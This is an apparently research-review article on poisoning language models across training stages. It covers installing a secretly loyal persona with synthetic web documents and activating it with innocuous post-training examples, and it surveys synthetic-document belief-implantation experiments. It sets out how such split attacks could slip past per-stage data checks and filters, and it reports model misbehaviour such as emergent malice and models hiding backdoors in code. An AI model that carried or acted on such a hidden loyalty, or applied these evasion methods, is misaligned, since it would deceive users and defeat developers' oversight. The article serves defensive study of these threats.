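# Multi-stage data poisoning: installing a persona through synthetic pretraining documents and activating it in post-training

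## Training stages, poisoned data and personas

Data poisoning means adding examples to a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are vulnerable to it because their developers train them on enormous amounts of text that other people wrote. Developers also train them in stages, each with its own data, so an attacker could split an attack across them. Documents in an early stage might describe a character, such as an AI system that quietly favours one company. Ordinary-looking examples in a later stage might then lead the model to behave as that character. Whether this could work depends on what data goes into each stage, who can add to it and how closely anyone checks it.

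### The training pipeline

Few developers publish what they train on, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and commercial recipes differ in the details, but the order of the stages is typical.

| Stage | What one item looks like | Amount in Olmo 3 |
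|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A web page, academic paper or code file | 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents |
| Midtraining | A selected web page, a worked maths problem, a question with its answer | 100 billion tokens in 236 million documents |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | A prompt with the response wanted | About 2.27 million examples |
| Preference training | A prompt with a better and a worse response | 200,000 prompts |
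| Reinforcement learning | A prompt with a way of scoring answers | About 105,000 prompts |

A token is a word or a piece of one. The last three rows are the stages of post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The figures are for the Olmo variant that reasons at length before it answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the whole Olmo family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining text.

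In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a document from the tokens before it. Most of Olmo 3's corpus comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so anyone who publishes on the web may be supplying training text. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents. Automatic rules against spam, odd lengths, repetition and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each document for quality, and the best-scoring text could enter the final mix up to seven times. Nobody can read a corpus of this size, which is why Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, call such datasets "to some degree unverifiable". The filters are also designed to remove junk, and a well-written article about an imaginary AI system isn't junk. Fluent model-written prose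 would probably score well, because the examples of good text used to train Olmo's classifier included chatbot conversations.

Midtraining keeps the same prediction task as pretraining but uses a smaller, chosen corpus. In Olmo 3, about 57 of the 100 billion midtraining tokens come from sources that the team labels synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote them. Most of this is maths, code and question-answering, whereas the synthetic documents relevant to persona poisoning are texts such as articles or reports that a model writes to serve as training data. Still, machine authorship raises no suspicion when more than half the corpus is already synthetic. The public can also influence the corpus indirectly, because the Olmo team had a commercial model turn Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions.

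The team typically vetted a candidate dataset by training a model briefly on 5 billion of its tokens mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then comparing benchmark scores. This is a good way to find out whether the data improve a model's maths, but not what else the model learns from them.

The amount of midtraining varies a lot between models, partly because developers define the stage differently. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists one trillion of the nine trillion training tokens for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models as midtraining. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), leading coding models now train on hundreds of billions of tokens of midtraining data, much of it long records of software agents at work.

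Supervised fine-tuning is the first stage that trains the model on examples of how to answer. The standard objective, given in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is to minimise −log π(y | x) for each prompt x and wanted response y, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to that response. The model therefore learns to imitate those responses. Olmo's prompts come largely from public collections, including some 83,000 from real people's chats with chatbots, and other developers' models generated most of the responses. Scripts removed unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition and mentions of rival developers, and ran code against tests. Only 290 of the 2.27 million examples are labelled "Olmo Identity Prompts".

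Preference training works from comparisons, and there are two common ways to do it. The older way starts with a separate reward model r, which learns to give the preferred response y⁺ a higher score than the rejected one y⁻. Developers then use an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to push the language model towards high-scoring responses, minus a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and maximises

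log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_SFT(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_SFT(y⁻ | x)] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the SFT model anchors the result. The expression grows when the model raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with where SFT left them. Both methods therefore use the SFT model as their reference point, so whatever SFT has put there is part of the baseline. For Olmo 3's reasoning variant, the team took preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a model about fifty times smaller. It filtered the preferred responses by topic and for mentions of other models' identities, and left the rejected ones unfiltered on purpose, since a bad response can make a useful contrast.

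In the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model writes its own responses instead of copying supplied ones. A program then checks them, for example by testing whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. Olmo 3 uses a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones score 1 while the rest score 0. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, and the update makes the better answers more likely. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the algorithm drops the prompt. To poison this stage, an attacker would have to tamper with the prompts or the scorer. About a fifth of Olmo 3's prompts are general chat, however, which is only loosely checkable because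 another language model awards the score.

Researchers disagree about how well developers check post-training data. Zhang and colleagues write that companies often verify it by hand and curate it heavily. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) agree that outsiders can rarely access this data. But they think it probably gets less vetting than web data, because companies expect poison from the internet and may underestimate the risk from their own insiders. Sanderson and colleagues point out that much of it comes from third parties whose integrity developers cannot always confirm. None of them measures how thoroughly developers check the data. Olmo 3 best fits Sanderson and colleagues' description, though an open project has more reason than a company to build on public datasets. Two million examples are too many to read one by one, and the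 checks that Olmo's team reports mostly cover correctness, format and topic.

### What a poisoner can install

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a poisoning attacker as able to control a subset of the training data by adding or altering samples. Researchers call the size of that subset the attacker's budget. Zhang and colleagues use a budget of 0.1% in most of their work, which is one billion tokens in every trillion and would be almost six billion tokens for a corpus like Olmo 3's.

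Much of the research on poisoned language models concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. For example, a backdoor might be meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. If the model complies with 150 of 200 such requests when the trigger is present, the ASR is 75%. If it complies with 4 of the same 200 requests without the trigger, the rate is 2%. The rate without the trigger matters as much as the rate with it, because a model that complies with everything would also score highly on the triggered requests. ASRs from different studies are not always comparable, because studies can judge success differently. Sanderson and colleagues judged responses by hand, while Zhang and colleagues used a classifier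 to judge harmful responses.

A poisoner might try to install a fact, a fixed response to a trigger, or a disposition, and these differ in how a tester could find them.

A fact is a claim the model comes to treat as true. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues poisoned models with dialogues that misstated which of two US states is larger, or that always preferred one brand of printer. This attack needs no trigger and reaches every user who raises the topic, but anyone who thinks to ask the question can also discover it.

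The backdoor just described is a fixed response to a trigger. In another of the same experiments, the attack was meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain string appeared. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the output in advance. A tester who does not know the trigger may see a model that behaves normally.

A disposition is a tendency that affects a model's behaviour across many situations, including ones the attacker never thought of. A model disposed to favour a company might recommend its products to a shopper, play down its faults in a market report and choose its software when writing code. No single answer reveals the tendency, and its attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on which situations a tester picks. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests, and Banerjee and Aarne consider it the most severe long-term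 threat of this kind.

The boundaries are not sharp. A disposition can have a trigger, and a false belief about a company can look like a bias in its favour. But a disposition has to carry over to new cases, so a character is a better way to specify one than a list of cues and responses.

### Personas

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across the documents of one speaker. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, because they respond consistently to each kind of situation. Their behaviour can therefore be predicted from the persona and the situation together.

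Representing characters helps a model predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pretrained model to an author. In its example story, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know. Pretraining on billions of documents thus teaches a model to write a vast range of characters. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when someone chats with it.

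On this account, a model can learn to describe a character without acting as that character. A model trained on many documents about a thief still responds as the Assistant in a chat. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) measures this difference by scoring how strongly a response expresses a given persona. The score can be low under the default prompt and high when the prompt asks for the persona.

There is evidence for the same gap inside the network. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) searched internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, for directions that correspond to four character traits. The directions were present within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Post-training changed how strongly the traits showed, with most of the suppression at the DPO stage, but did not erase the directions. So good behaviour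 after post-training is weak evidence that a model no longer represents a bad character. It is less clear how far this extends to a character invented by an attacker, because general traits appear throughout ordinary text, whereas a model would have to learn an invented character from the documents the attacker managed to insert.

A model trained only on descriptions of a behavior can carry it out when instructed to. Marks and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and others trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so, but when the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. In the attack discussed here, later training, rather than an instruction, would have to get the model to act as the persona it had read about. This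 is called activating the persona, a term unrelated to a network's internal activations. It might work because, as Marks and colleagues suggest, training on a response to a prompt makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response.

However, a model can also adopt a character's traits from descriptions alone. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the characters' traits could still appear in the Assistant. Some were arbitrary habits, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated cue, which are hard to explain as the selection of a coherent persona from pretraining. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. For an attacker, such leakage might make the second stage unnecessary, but it might also reveal the character early, while the developer is still testing.

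Under per-stage monitoring, a reviewer checks the data or model from each training stage separately. Sanderson and colleagues studied attacks on successive post-training stages that can look negligible when tested one at a time, but the poisoned data in their study include plainly harmful answers, which a careful reader could recognise. Persona poisoning could be harder to detect, because a reader might accept the documents as mere descriptions and the later examples as ordinary good answers, even if the two sets together produced a harmful model.

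## The argument that a poisoned persona could be split across stages

The idea of splitting the attack comes from research on secret loyalties. Joe Kwon proposed it in a February 2026 LessWrong post, *Pre-training data poisoning likely makes installing secret loyalties easier*. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026), published that May, gives a shorter version and lists split attacks among those that still need feasibility research. In the post, Kwon supports the argument with other people's experiments, none of which tested the attack itself.

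A secretly loyal model serves an actor that Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues call its principal, which could be a state, a company or an executive at an AI developer. Their definition also requires that someone installed the loyalty intentionally. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described this as unintended behaviour that arose from information the model had about its own origins. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, although it would have looked much the same to users.

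Loyalties vary in how widely they activate and in how much the model decides for itself. A narrow loyalty works like an ordinary backdoor, in which a fixed cue triggers a fixed action. A model with a broad loyalty looks for chances to help its principal in every conversation and works out how to do so. Researchers have built models with narrow loyalties, but Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues consider it an open question whether current methods can produce broad ones. Installing a persona might be one way to produce them.

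### The two-stage hypothesis

Kwon argues that knowledge gained in pretraining could make a later attack easier, while conceding that knowing about loyal agents does not make a model loyal. If an attacker poisons only the post-training data, those examples have to teach the model who the principal is, what the principal wants and how a loyal agent behaves, and also get the model to behave that way. This takes a lot of examples, many of them explicit, which gives a reviewer many chances to notice one.

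If pretraining documents have already described a character who serves the principal, the later examples only have to point to that character, so the attacker can use fewer of them and might not have to mention loyalty at all. Kwon cites research on "weird generalization", in which models fine-tuned on biographical details adopted the whole persona those details described, even though each detail was harmless and not enough to identify anyone. An attacker might do the same with an invented character, such as a loyal agent in a novel.

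The documents would also enter the training data at the stage where each item is probably checked least. Kwon notes that 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Kwon suggests that teaching a model about a character should take less data, or less conspicuous data, because it changes the model's knowledge more than its behaviour. That is far from certain, because a trigger and its response can be a few words long, while a character detailed enough to guide behaviour in unfamiliar situations may take many documents to describe. Kwon says the amount needed is an open question.

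Kwon suggests that pretraining text could include not only descriptions but also material formatted like the training examples used in later stages, such as records of an agent reasoning through decisions. The model would then learn to produce the behaviour during pretraining, a stage that reviewers check less closely. The documents might also weaken safety monitors that a developer builds from the same pretrained model.

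Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues warn that a split attack "may appear innocuous at each stage in isolation". However, splitting the attack moves the revealing content without removing it. In an earlier post, *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon points out that the poisoned data must at least identify the principal and establish the loyalty. In a split attack, that content goes into the pretraining documents. A reviewer might find an article about an AI that quietly serves a certain company odd. But the web is full of fiction and speculation about AI systems with hidden aims, and the reviewer couldn't tell from the article that later data will make use of it.

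### The persona selection model

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues holds that post-training refines one of the characters learned in pretraining, which would explain why harmless examples could call up a particular character. In its formal version, a language model learns a distribution over personas in pretraining, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example, a prompt x with a response y, is evidence that shifts weight toward hypotheses that predict the Assistant would answer x with y and away from those that predict something else. Post-training leaves a revised distribution, and the character the language model plays still depends partly on the context of the conversation and on chance.

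The theory helps explain some otherwise strange results. Models trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests also expressed a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that a person who slips vulnerabilities into someone else's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training favours malicious characters. When researchers reworded the prompts to ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this effect, because the model was now following instructions. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, one pattern of internal activity strongly controlled this broad misbehaviour, and the same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Fine-tuning seems to have drawn on a type of character that the model already represented.

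If the theory is right, poisoned documents could make the model more inclined, before post-training begins, to treat the Assistant as the attacker's character. They could also change what the model treats as evidence for that character. An answer that mentions a love of chess is evidence for a particular character only if the model has learned that this character loves chess. An attacker who invents a character can therefore tie harmless traits to a hidden loyalty, and later training on those traits might also instill the loyalty. Alignment researchers use a similar principle in model spec midtraining, where they train a model on documents about its intended values before fine-tuning it.

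### An illustration with odds

Bayes' rule turns the argument into arithmetic. The numbers below are an illustration, and nobody has measured them in a real model. Compare two hypotheses: that the Assistant is the attacker's persona, and that it is an ordinary assistant. After n examples,

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ.

Each likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of the example's response if the Assistant were the persona, divided by its probability if the Assistant were ordinary. If the persona starts with odds of one in a million and each example favours it by 2 to 1, 20 examples multiply the odds by 1,048,576, which makes them about even. If earlier documents had already raised the odds to one in a thousand, about 10 examples would be enough, because they multiply the odds by 1,024.

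| How strongly each example favours the persona | Examples needed from odds of one in a million | Examples needed from odds of one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | about 20 | about 10 |
| 1.5 to 1 | about 34 | about 17 |
| 1.1 to 1 | about 145 | about 72 |

The attacker could also keep the number of examples the same and make each one subtler. Starting from odds of one in a thousand, 20 examples reach even odds if each favours the persona by 1.41 to 1. This supports Kwon's claim that the later data can be fewer or less conspicuous. But in this example, the documents have to raise the starting odds a thousandfold just to halve the number of examples needed.

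A filter that checks examples one at a time would miss the attack. Suppose it rejects any response that is at least 100 times as likely to come from the persona as from an ordinary assistant. Each poisoned example is only twice as likely, so all twenty pass, although together they favour the persona by more than a million to one. Lowering the threshold to 2 would reject a lot of innocent data, because almost any response with some personality is more likely to come from some characters than from others. Real defenders would also be at a big disadvantage, because they wouldn't know which persona to look for.

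The calculation rests on assumptions that may well be false. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the examples are independent under each hypothesis. Twenty responses that all display the same trait are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty, and in the extreme case they favour the persona by only 2 to 1 in total. The calculation also compares only two hypotheses, but there are more. Examples that show a formal, cautious, chess-loving assistant favour every persona with those traits, and the model might settle on a harmless one.

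The calculation also leaves out the clean data. If each of Olmo 3's roughly 2.27 million fine-tuning examples favoured an ordinary assistant by 1.00001 to 1, together they would favour it by about seven billion to one, far more than twenty poisoned examples could overcome. The clean examples would leave the odds unchanged only if the persona would have answered them just as an ordinary assistant would. A secretly loyal character could meet that condition more easily than an openly villainous one, because it behaves normally unless its principal's interests are at stake.

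Finally, training a neural network may not work like Bayesian inference. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and the result can depend on the order of the examples and how often they are repeated. The network might learn a turn of phrase without any broader change in character. Marks and colleagues judge that the evidence doesn't fully support the view that fine-tuning simply conditions a model on its training examples. For instance, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles appeared to learn new abilities from scratch, rather than only selecting among characters they already had.

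Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) met a practical version of this problem when they tried to install a well-behaved persona during pretraining. Post-training may select a neighbouring character instead of the intended one, and they call preventing this the persona binding problem. In their early results from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the safety benefit vanished when fine-tuning marked the start of the assistant's turn differently from pretraining. This happened even though they controlled both stages, and an outsider who writes documents for the web controls far less.

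### Knowing a principal and serving one

How much the documents would help depends on what makes a loyalty hard to install. In the earlier post, Kwon argued that installing a loyalty probably takes more data than installing a simple backdoor, because the model has to represent the principal, identify what would advance the principal's interests in different contexts and apply this to new situations. A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that current models have already learned who the Chinese Communist Party are, roughly what they want and how someone secretly loyal to them would act, so a short instruction would be enough to make a model act that way. The commenter thought the model's actions would become less predictable only if the principal was unfamiliar, such as a made-up trade union.

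The commenter added that pretraining text contains many examples of people who push an agenda while trying not to be obvious about it, such as advertisers, influencers and propagandists. A model should therefore already be good at this behaviour, and a fairly small amount of training should be enough to connect the behaviour to almost any well-known principal.

Kwon accepted the point about knowledge but still thought motivation would be hard to instil. Kwon saw playing a known character on cue as quite different from reasoning strategically on someone's behalf, and thought a model might do the first without acquiring a robust disposition to do the second. For example, a model trained to give supporters of a government unusually good advice might not help that government when writing code for a rival's military. The commenter thought the two tasks sounded about equally complex, and that the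 best way to find out was to do the training.

Both positions challenge the two-stage hypothesis. If the commenter is right, an attacker with a famous principal hardly needs the documents, because ordinary web text has already supplied the knowledge. If Kwon is right, the documents supply only the knowledge, which is the easy part, and leave the motivation to post-training, where the attacker wants to be inconspicuous. The best reply is that the documents can also connect harmless traits to a loyalty, a connection missing from ordinary text, so that the motivation comes as part of the character. Experiments would have to show whether a model would then adopt the whole character or only the traits that the later examples display.

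Kwon also considers the stronger possibility that enough vivid, consistent accounts of loyal behaviour might give the model some inclination to behave that way. *Story Imprinting* makes this more believable because it found that characters' traits carried over from stories to the Assistant, though those traits were much simpler than loyalty. Kwon regards the possibility as uncertain and says the argument works without it. But bare knowledge would add little for a famous principal, so the argument may depend on this possibility more than Kwon allows.

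### Reasons to doubt an early start

In *Secretly Loyal AIs* (October 2025), Dave Banerjee was more sceptical of pretraining as a route. Among ways to install a secret loyalty, he rated the plausibility of pretraining poisoning as low, training in a triggered behaviour during post-training as medium, and getting an automated AI researcher to find a new method as very high. He reasoned that the attacker would see little of what happened to the data, and that a model partway through pretraining might be too limited to adopt a sophisticated loyalty. He added that later training might remove the loyalty, and that an early start would give the developer more opportunities to discover it.

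Banerjee also supposed that a sophisticated loyalty might take 100 times as much poison as a simple backdoor, or 0.01% of the pretraining data, and tentatively thought that this much might be easy to catch. For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.01% is about 590 million tokens. That is a lot of text to produce and place, but only a tenth of the share that Zhang and colleagues give their attacker in most of their experiments.

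Several of these objections have less force against a split attack, because they assume that pretraining must produce a model loyal to the attacker. If the documents only need to leave behind knowledge of a character, even a fairly limited model could learn it, and early tests would find no disloyal behaviour. Later training might also suppress a trait without removing the model's representation of it, as *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found for general character traits. But the attacker would still have little idea whether the documents had passed filtering and taught the model the character, and the developer would have longer to find them.

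By 2026 Banerjee ranked pretraining poisoning higher than before. Banerjee and Aarne name it as one of the two main routes for tampering with a model, largely because an attacker needs no access to the company developing the model. They are still unsure whether it can produce a sophisticated loyalty, which may require more precise changes than an attacker can make so indirectly.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), another forum post, argues that a loyalty inserted at the end of training is most likely to succeed because no further training follows to weaken it. An attacker who acts earlier would also have to make the model resist retraining. In practice, developers keep updating their models after release, so there is no fixed end to aim for. This reasoning favours late activation, but it is a weaker objection to planting documents early if the knowledge in them survives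 the training in between.

The same post discusses the risk that a loyalty spreads in ways the attacker did not want. Training a model to favour North Korea's position on a few topics might make it support authoritarian governments in general, which would be much easier to notice. The post treats this as a minor obstacle, since two experiments with directly trained loyalties found no such spillover. The risk may be greater in a split attack, because the model could more easily infer the wrong character from examples that only hint at the intended one.

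### Who could reach both stages

A split attack requires placing documents in a model's pretraining data and examples in its post-training data. An outsider can supply the documents by publishing them, although Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. The post-training examples are harder for an outsider to place, but some developers learn from users' reactions. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that attackers could draw slanted answers out of a chatbot and give them a thumbs-up, hoping the developer trains on the ratings. When a developer builds on public datasets, as the Olmo team did, an outsider may be able to supply only the prompts, not the responses.

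An insider is much better placed. An employee who works on post-training may be able to see how the filters work and write examples that pass them, and can publish documents on the web like anyone else. This employee could more simply train the loyalty in directly, but might split the attack to conceal it. Banerjee and Aarne note that simple post-training backdoors are somewhat easier to detect because the triggers appear in plain text in the data. If a developer keeps and audits a record of its post-training data, a split attack leaves only harmless-looking examples there. Split attacks may become more attractive as these audits improve.

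Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives for scrutiny partly because they could have the authority to override security controls. A state could publish the documents itself and recruit an employee to carry out the post-training stage. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a set of research plans for defenders, lists outsiders, insiders, misaligned AI systems and combinations of them as possible attackers. An AI system that helps to produce training data for several stages would not need an accomplice.

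Two parties could also conceivably complete the attack without coordinating. Someone might publish documents about a character, and the developer's own fine-tuning data might happen to activate it. This would be an unlikely coincidence for most characters, but less unlikely for one that closely resembled the polite, careful AI assistant developers already train their models to be.

Marks and colleagues describe a case in which an assistant took on a trait from stories without anyone planning it. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal and let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, and think the model drew on familiar portrayals of AI. Because the opening words strongly prompted the model to describe a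 secret goal, the example is weak evidence about what a model would do without them.

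## Experiments on implanting beliefs with synthetic documents

The two-stage hypothesis assumes that documents can teach a model about an invented character, and that the model will then use what it learned. Researchers have tested a similar idea using false facts instead of characters. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), trains a model on many model-written texts that treat a chosen claim as true. They developed it for safety research, for example to replace dangerous knowledge with harmless falsehoods, or to mislead an untrustworthy model about how closely anyone is monitoring it.

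### How the method works

SDF starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. For the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F, the description might explain why professional bakers prefer the higher temperature. A language model then writes thousands of varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers train the target model to predict these documents token by token, as in pretraining. Because the documents are not chats, a model that later gives the false answer in a chat has carried the claim over to a different kind of text.

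Earlier projects had used synthetic documents to build test models. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, studied the method itself, usually with 40,000 documents per experiment. They say a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts, so the result depends on which contexts are chosen. A forum post that repeats some of their experiments, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, argues that models have many belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, and that measuring these tendencies is the core problem.

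Wang and colleagues' tests ranged from multiple-choice questions to a much harder one, in which the model read full descriptions of the true and false versions and had to decide which was more likely. On that test, belief fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve a physics problem but recognised it as false when it saw both descriptions.

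A model can even act on a claim that it consistently rejects. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on documents claiming that human reviewers skip any code below a certain kind of comment. They then instructed it to hide backdoors, meaning security holes rather than triggered behaviours, in code. On the hardest test, the model almost never judged the claim true, but it sometimes added such comments to its code anyway. Stating the claim in the prompt also led to such comments, so the documents were not necessary here. Still, an auditor who only asks a model what it believes could miss planted information that affects its behaviour.

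### How deeply a claim takes hold

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested 24 false claims, mostly on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They compared SDF with stating the claim persuasively in a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) and with directly editing the weights that store the fact. They measured the depth of a belief in three ways.

The first tests measured whether the model used the claim in tasks that did not ask about it. A model that believes the cake claim should write the wrong temperature into software for a smart oven. It should also give a different estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, because hotter ovens wear differently. Models given a claim through prompting or SDF passed these tests for most claims, while models given one through weight editing largely failed.

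The researchers then tested whether the beliefs held up when challenged. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. SDF models mostly kept their beliefs, apart from the most absurd ones, and often tried to persuade the second model. Extra reasoning also did little to dislodge the beliefs. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

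The third measure used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether it represents a statement as true. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the correct versions as false. But they did the same for prompted claims, which the models readily abandoned, so passing this test proves little. A stricter test used an 8-billion-parameter model with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted in it, plus 20 facts it had already learned. For each of these 60 topics, the researchers trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. This method detected all but the most plausible of the implanted falsehoods.

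| Kind of false claim | Example | Result of SDF | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Took hold | Missed all of them |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Took hold | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly took hold | Detected them |
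| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny | Detected them |

A model may still believe a claim even if a probe can detect that the claim was implanted. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe partly relied on this. They also found that the probability a model gave to the false answer before training predicted how successfully the claim was implanted, explaining roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

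This favours an attacker who invents a character. A fictional AI system at a fictional company contradicts nothing in the rest of the training data, much like an event that happens after the data ends. But ordinary post-training provides plenty of evidence against the claim that the assistant itself is that character.

Across several model families with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, belief in the false claims stayed level or increased with model size. When Slocum and colleagues first trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' write-up of the method, implanting the false claims worked just as well. These models are small by current standards, however, and the researchers leave open whether more capable systems would learn to discount such documents.

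### Which documents work

Making synthetic documents more consistent with each other substantially strengthened a model's belief in the claim, as did making their support for it clearer and more direct. Making them more realistic did little. Slocum and colleagues tested this by starting with poor documents that contradicted the background story, supported the claim only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine authorship, such as unfilled placeholders. They then had a model revise the documents to improve one quality at a time. Attributing the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference.

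Wang and colleagues found by accident that consistency matters. They initially reported that a final revision step greatly strengthened belief. In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that a bug had prevented the model that wrote the first drafts from receiving the background story, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly.

With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, making the documents more varied barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in indirect reasoning. Variety would probably matter for a persona as well.

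Given these findings, an attacker planting documents on the web would not need to imitate a trusted source or hide that a machine wrote the text. But the attacker would need many documents that agree with each other and make their point plainly, and a defender can search for such documents. Vague hints would be harder to notice but would teach the model less.

Labelling the documents as false also provides little defence. In one test, Slocum and colleagues opened every document with a statement that it was synthetic and designed to make a model believe something untrue. In another, they also listed which parts were wrong. Both warnings weakened belief only in obvious falsehoods. The model could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but apparently made little use of this ability during training.

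The researchers did prevent the beliefs from forming by training a model on chats instead of documents, with instructions to pretend that the false claim was true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer expressed the belief. They suggest that the training affected the role the model was playing but not its normal character. The same instruction worked less well at the top of a document, so a developer could not count on a label such as "fiction" to make planted stories harmless.

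### How much text it takes

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief in the implanted claims usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Kwon expected a character to require less data than the 250 documents used for a simple backdoor. These results suggest it would require more, but the comparison is rough because most of the claims conflicted with the model's existing knowledge, and a new character would not.

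Five million tokens would be less than 0.0001% of Olmo 3's pretraining text, or 0.005% of its midtraining text. In these experiments, by contrast, synthetic documents made up half of the training text, with ordinary web pages as the other half, and they were the last thing the model learned. We can't tell from these results whether the same number of documents would work when scattered through trillions of tokens.

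*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) gives some idea of what happens when true and false statements compete during continual pretraining, in which a developer updates a finished model with new text. The researchers trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known facts and varied the share of statements that were false.

| Share of statements that were false | Share of answers that gave the false version |
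|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

The share of unclear answers changed little, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones. The change tended to come in sudden jumps between long stable periods. When every statement was false, the change became visible after about 1,000 training steps, or around a million tokens at 1,024 tokens a step. This is close to the lower end of Slocum and colleagues' range.

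The percentages in the left-hand column are shares of a training text that contained only statements of these facts, not shares of a normal corpus. A poisoner who controls 10% of the training text about one topic might control a tiny fraction of the whole corpus. The experiment suggests that correct statements offer some protection, which would be more useful to a well-documented company than against an invented character that nobody else has written about.

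### Side effects

In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models trained on the synthetic documents alone sometimes brought up the implanted claim in barely related conversations. Mixing in ordinary web text reduced this, and a change to the training procedure reduced it further. An outsider could not change the training procedure, but real pretraining would dilute the documents with far more ordinary text than the researchers used. Even with both measures, models often named the implanted claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. The researchers attribute this to the many expressions of surprise in the documents, so leaving those out might prevent it.

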